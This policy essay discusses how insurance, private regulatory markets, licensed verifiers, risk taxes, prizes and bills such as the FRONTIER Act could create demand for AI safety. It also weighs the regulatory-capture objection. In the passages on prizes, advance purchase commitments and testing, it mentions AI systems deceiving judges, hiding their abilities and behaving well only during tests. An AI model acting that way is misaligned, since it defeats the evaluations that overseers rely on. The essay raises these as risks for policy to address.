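So far, AI insurance is developing the way cyber insurance did. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* describes how insurers first covered cyberattacks unintentionally, then excluded them, and finally sold separate policies. No general law required businesses to buy these policies and no special government fund backed them, but laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches gave businesses a reason to want cover.

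For years cyber insurers mostly spread losses among their customers. They competed for a growing market, often relied on short security questionnaires, and had little idea which precautions worked. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, they raised prices and began requiring basic measures such as backups and a second login step for staff. Those measures probably prevented some attacks, but many security experts had long recommended them.

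Insurers also tried to avoid the largest losses. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which Western governments blame on Russia, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Several insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, arguing that the attack was an act of war. After courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck, the two sides settled. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its insurers' cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by governments.

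Cyber insurers have even made it harder to learn from attacks. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often send a customer who has been hacked to a lawyer first. The lawyer may tell investigators not to write a full report, so that victims of the breach can't use the findings in court. An AI insurer would have the same reason to keep an accident quiet, since it pays when the victims win. Any law that makes developers buy insurance should therefore make them and their insurers share what they learn from accidents.

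## Which rules would create demand for the safety that markets leave out?

An insurer will reward only precautions that reduce what it might have to pay, so insurance won't create demand for protection against larger disasters. A law can create that demand by requiring companies to buy precautions they would otherwise do without.

Some companies that make DNA for laboratories already check orders for dangerous germs, but they may lose impatient customers to rivals that don't. A law requiring every maker to check would remove that disadvantage, and a startup with faster screening software could sell it to the whole industry. In 2024 the US government adopted a narrower rule, telling scientists with federal funding to buy only from makers that screen their orders. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Startups may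 hesitate to develop screening products if the next government can remove the rule that creates demand for them.

The table compares the main tools. Each one corrects a different failure and needs somebody able to supply the safety.

| Tool | Failure it addresses | Who would supply the safety | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside checks | Buyers and the public can't judge a model | Licensed private companies and nonprofits | Developers pick lenient checkers |
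| Liability and compulsory insurance | Harm to outsiders | Developers, insurers and safety startups | The harm exceeds what anyone can pay |
| Minimum standards | Companies stop spending too early | Whichever company the standard covers | In Tsoy's model, a standard for the wrong company changes little |
| A tax on risk | Harm to outsiders | Developers looking for a lower tax | Officials can't measure the risk |
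| Public purchase | Research that benefits everyone | Universities, nonprofits and startups | Governments buy too little, or the wrong thing |
| A shared speed limit | Racing between developers | Evaluators who check for cheating | Developers hide their progress or move abroad |

### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious plan for creating demand would make regulation itself a competitive business. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argue that governments lack the money and engineers to keep up with AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. They point out that in 2017 Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. For self-driving cars, their plan would work like this:

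1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each with its own method of achieving that outcome.
3. Every carmaker must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets rules for its clients and can fine them. It might demand their driving data and use AI to spot dangerous behaviour.
5. The government measures the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

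The private regulators compete on cost and convenience, but they are not supposed to compete on how much safety they require, because the government has already decided that. Officials might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Safety researchers could also leave an AI developer and start a business with guaranteed customers. The startups that moved into other work never had such customers.

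The plan suits cars better than frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield accept that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build the technology, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. Officials can also judge a car regulator by counting accidents, but they can't wait for AI catastrophes to find out which regulator is too lax. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much more expertise. Clark and Hadfield's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), says governments need enough technical skill to make the threat of losing a licence realistic.

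### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

A company that has to hire a regulator would probably prefer one that demands little. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $10 million a year by going easy on its clients, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Leniency is profitable unless the government has at least a 10% chance each year of catching the regulator and revoking its licence. If there are only two regulators, officials may be afraid to revoke either licence, and then leniency is profitable even if officials are certain to discover it.

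Something similar happened with credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In 1973 US financial rules began to depend on the ratings of a few approved agencies. In the same decade the agencies switched from charging investors for ratings to charging the borrowers they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top grades to mortgage investments that soon turned out to be junk. Clark and Hadfield blame weak supervision, citing a 2006 law that barred the securities regulator from regulating the agencies' methods. They also cite evidence that after some embarrassing errors, one agency, S&P, won back business by giving more favorable ratings than its rivals. The threat of removing a bad agency was hardly credible, because so many financial rules relied on its ratings.

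Clark and Hadfield also cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing select and manage many of the people who certified its planes on the government's behalf. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, but reviewed the work of only nine in a year. An independent private regulator would have had less of a conflict of interest, but it would also have needed supervision.

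Medical devices are a more hopeful case. Since 2017, five countries have accepted a single audit by an approved private auditor, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditor. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 to 2,711 in under two years. The increase shows that companies prefer one audit to five, but not that their devices are safer. Still, an auditor would find it harder to capture five governments than one.

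The surest way to stop developers from choosing a lenient regulator is to assign regulators at random, as the Gujarat pollution experiment did with auditors. Random assignment in AI would weaken the competition for clients that Clark and Hadfield rely on to lower prices and produce new methods. That tradeoff is probably worth making for a danger like biological weapons.

### What the bills would do

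California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft let approved private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would have paid well for that protection, and would have preferred the certifier that granted it most easily.

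The legislature removed the presumption before the governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Developers may pay these verifiers, but the payment can't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire one, and in a lawsuit an audit is relevant but not conclusive. The law may therefore help buyers find a competent auditor, but it creates little demand for audits.

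The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create demand for safety directly. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier and show it their unredacted records. The verifier would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

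The drafters evidently thought about lenient verifiers. Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, includes several safeguards:

- The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time.
- The government can order another assessment to check the findings.
- A verifier loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had recommended the right fixes and the developer ignored them.
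- It also loses its licence if its methods become obsolete.

But the developer still picks the verifier, and the bill makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits after a catastrophe. A victim would have to show "willful misconduct" by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity makes sense because no small testing company could pay for a disaster, and few would take the job if they might have to. But credit rating agencies also had legal protection from the people who relied on them. A lenient verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence, so a great deal would depend on the officials who supervise it.

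The bill was still with a House committee in mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a package that might include it. In October Anthropic circulated its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that this bill would have developers pay registered evaluators and would let only a judge halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

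### Buying safety with public money

Compulsory checks create customers for testing, but not for research that every developer could use for free. Governments can fund that research themselves, and already do on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, and another British agency, ARIA, has committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In the United States, a draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for three years for the federal centre that evaluates AI systems and develops voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide the money. The annual $100 million is about 0.0003% of US GDP, whereas Jones's model supports spending at least 1% of GDP in most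 simulations.

The government bears the loss if research funded by a grant fails, but it pays a prize only for success. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix security holes in widely used free software. It offered $29.5 million in prizes and gave the winning team $4 million in August 2025. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The contest worked because a judge can check whether a program still has a security hole. It would be much harder to judge a contest to make an AI system honest, because a system that was good at deceiving the judges might win.

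In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that nobody has made yet. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Drug companies then expanded production, and by 2020 more than 150 million children had been vaccinated. A government could similarly promise $500 million for a tool that reliably detects when a model is hiding its abilities. But at the time of the pledge, companies were already close to having suitable pneumococcal vaccines and knew how to test them in trials. There is no agreed test for the AI tool, so the money might go unclaimed or reward a tool that only appears to work.

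Governments also buy many ordinary products, and can insist on safe ones. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, when hardly any new American car had them. The order gave Ford a reason to make airbags before the law required them. A government could likewise refuse to buy AI from developers that don't allow outside evaluation. But a big customer can also discourage safety, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

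### Why a tax on risk may miss

A seemingly simpler option is to tax developers for the harm their models are expected to cause outsiders. If a model's expected harm is $200 million, its developer pays $200 million and will release it only if it is worth more than that. Jones's suggestion of a tax on AI chips and Trout's plan for government insurance both work roughly this way. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles explain why such a tax is hard to get right when officials can't observe what developers believe about the danger.

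Suppose two models look equally risky to the government, and either could cause a $10 billion accident. One developer knows from internal tests that its model has a 0.5% chance of causing such an accident, while the other knows that the chance for its model is 3.5%. Officials know only the average, 2%, so they charge each developer $200 million.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of releasing it | $150 million | $300 million |
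| True expected harm | $50 million | $350 million |
| Tax | $200 million | $200 million |
| Should the developer release it? | Yes | No |
| Does the developer release it? | No | Yes |

The tax leads to the wrong decision in both cases. Asking developers how safe their models are doesn't help, because each would save money by claiming that its model is safe. Charging them only after an accident would lead them to act on their own estimates of the risk, but an overconfident developer would still release too much, and no developer could pay for the worst accidents.

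Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles therefore favour a two-stage policy. The developer must first test the system for harm to others, and the results then determine whether it can go on general release. They find that neither testing nor official approval is enough alone. But if testing is cheap, combining it with liability comes close to the best possible outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

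In the example, testing would reveal which model was which. It would be less likely to catch a model that behaves well only during tests, or harm that appears only once millions of people use a system. The first stage is also dangerous, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

### Amodei's November proposals

Dario Amodei's plan combines several of these tools. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

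- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, not only when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
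- Regulators could stop models from passing certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

The law would cover only frontier developers, and states could pass stricter laws. Amodei doesn't say what the capability levels should be. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

The last two principles go beyond the testing that the FRONTIER Act would require, because they would slow every American developer at once. Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but only for 14 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

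Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the proposed legal wait is too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the dangerous period included four AI models subject to the wait, this would add at most 8 to 12 months. In Gan's model of the race, a 12-month delay for everyone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, a large improvement that still leaves a terrible risk. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could keep using their older models to build new ones during the wait.

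Bullock likes the essay but doubts Anthropic will fight for it, since the only federal bill the company has backed is its much weaker October draft. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, expects developers to find the risk assessments easy to game. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators don't know how to tell which models will be dangerous, so official approval might let companies "continue dangerously".

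### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks thinks such rules would mainly protect the companies that ask for them. In an August attack on an earlier plan, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait for tests while China got ahead.

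In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their models scared them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument. He said the two companies need nobody's permission because they lead the field. He also argued that caution is good business, since they could owe enormous damages after a serious cyberattack and customers already avoid unpredictable models. If they insist on a regulatory framework first, he wrote, they really want regulatory capture. Sacks also said that METR was not independent because it had ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

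A leading developer can slow down without a law, as Sacks says, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so for short periods. But in Gan's model, one careful company out of three reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as a rule that binds all three. Liability and customers don't make up the difference, for the same reasons that the $20 billion precaution was unprofitable.

The complaint about METR is partly fair, because AI safety is a small field with overlapping donors, staff and friendships. But METR takes no money from developers, and it has criticised Anthropic's evidence more harshly than an evaluator under developers' influence would. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, which seems better than having no evaluators.

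Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits burden small companies most because they cost about the same whatever the company's size, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A $20 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The column also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without letting in a new major carrier.

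Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15% after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018. The remaining business became concentrated among fewer suppliers, and Google gained share. The effect had faded by the end of the year, perhaps because enforcement was weak.

Amodei's plan answers some of these objections, since it exempts smaller companies and keeps existing liability. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier only for the largest developers. But exemptions have to be drafted carefully. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sacks said this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is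 reasonable, because computing gets cheaper every year.

A shortage of verifiers could also keep newcomers out. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuseonx, describes a hypothetical case with three qualified verifiers and a nine-month waiting list, which would work much like a ban. A government that requires verification should therefore help train verifiers first.

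Regulatory capture can make rules too weak as well as too strict. Boeing used its influence over the aviation regulator to get less scrutiny of its own planes, not to keep out small planemakers. Capture that weakens rules is much worse for catastrophic risk, because a rule that shuts out some rivals may still make AI safer, while an ineffective rule makes people think they are protected when they aren't.

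### Rules that age, and developers that leave

Any rule about AI may soon be out of date. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the draft had no special rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them before the law passed in 2024. Rules can stay useful longer if they set outcomes instead of methods and require verifiers to keep their own methods current. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than detailed rules can.

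But the FRONTIER Act is also flawed, because it lets officials raise the amount of computing above which a model counts as frontier but not lower it. Raising it protects small companies as computing gets cheaper. But if better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, that model would fall outside the rules until Congress changed the law.

Developers might also move to avoid the rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had no permit to test them. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where the rules were looser, and in March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian. This is good evidence that companies can move testing to wherever the rules are weakest. It is also a good reason to apply the rules across a whole country, and to any model sold there, wherever the developer trained it, because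 a company can move its engineers more easily than it can give up American customers.

Such a rule would still not bind a Chinese developer that sells only in China, and the FRONTIER Act could not slow that developer down. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China, limiting China's remote use of foreign data centres and seeking an agreement on safety. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If he is right, American rules can last only as long as the American lead, which is a reason to use that time for safety research.
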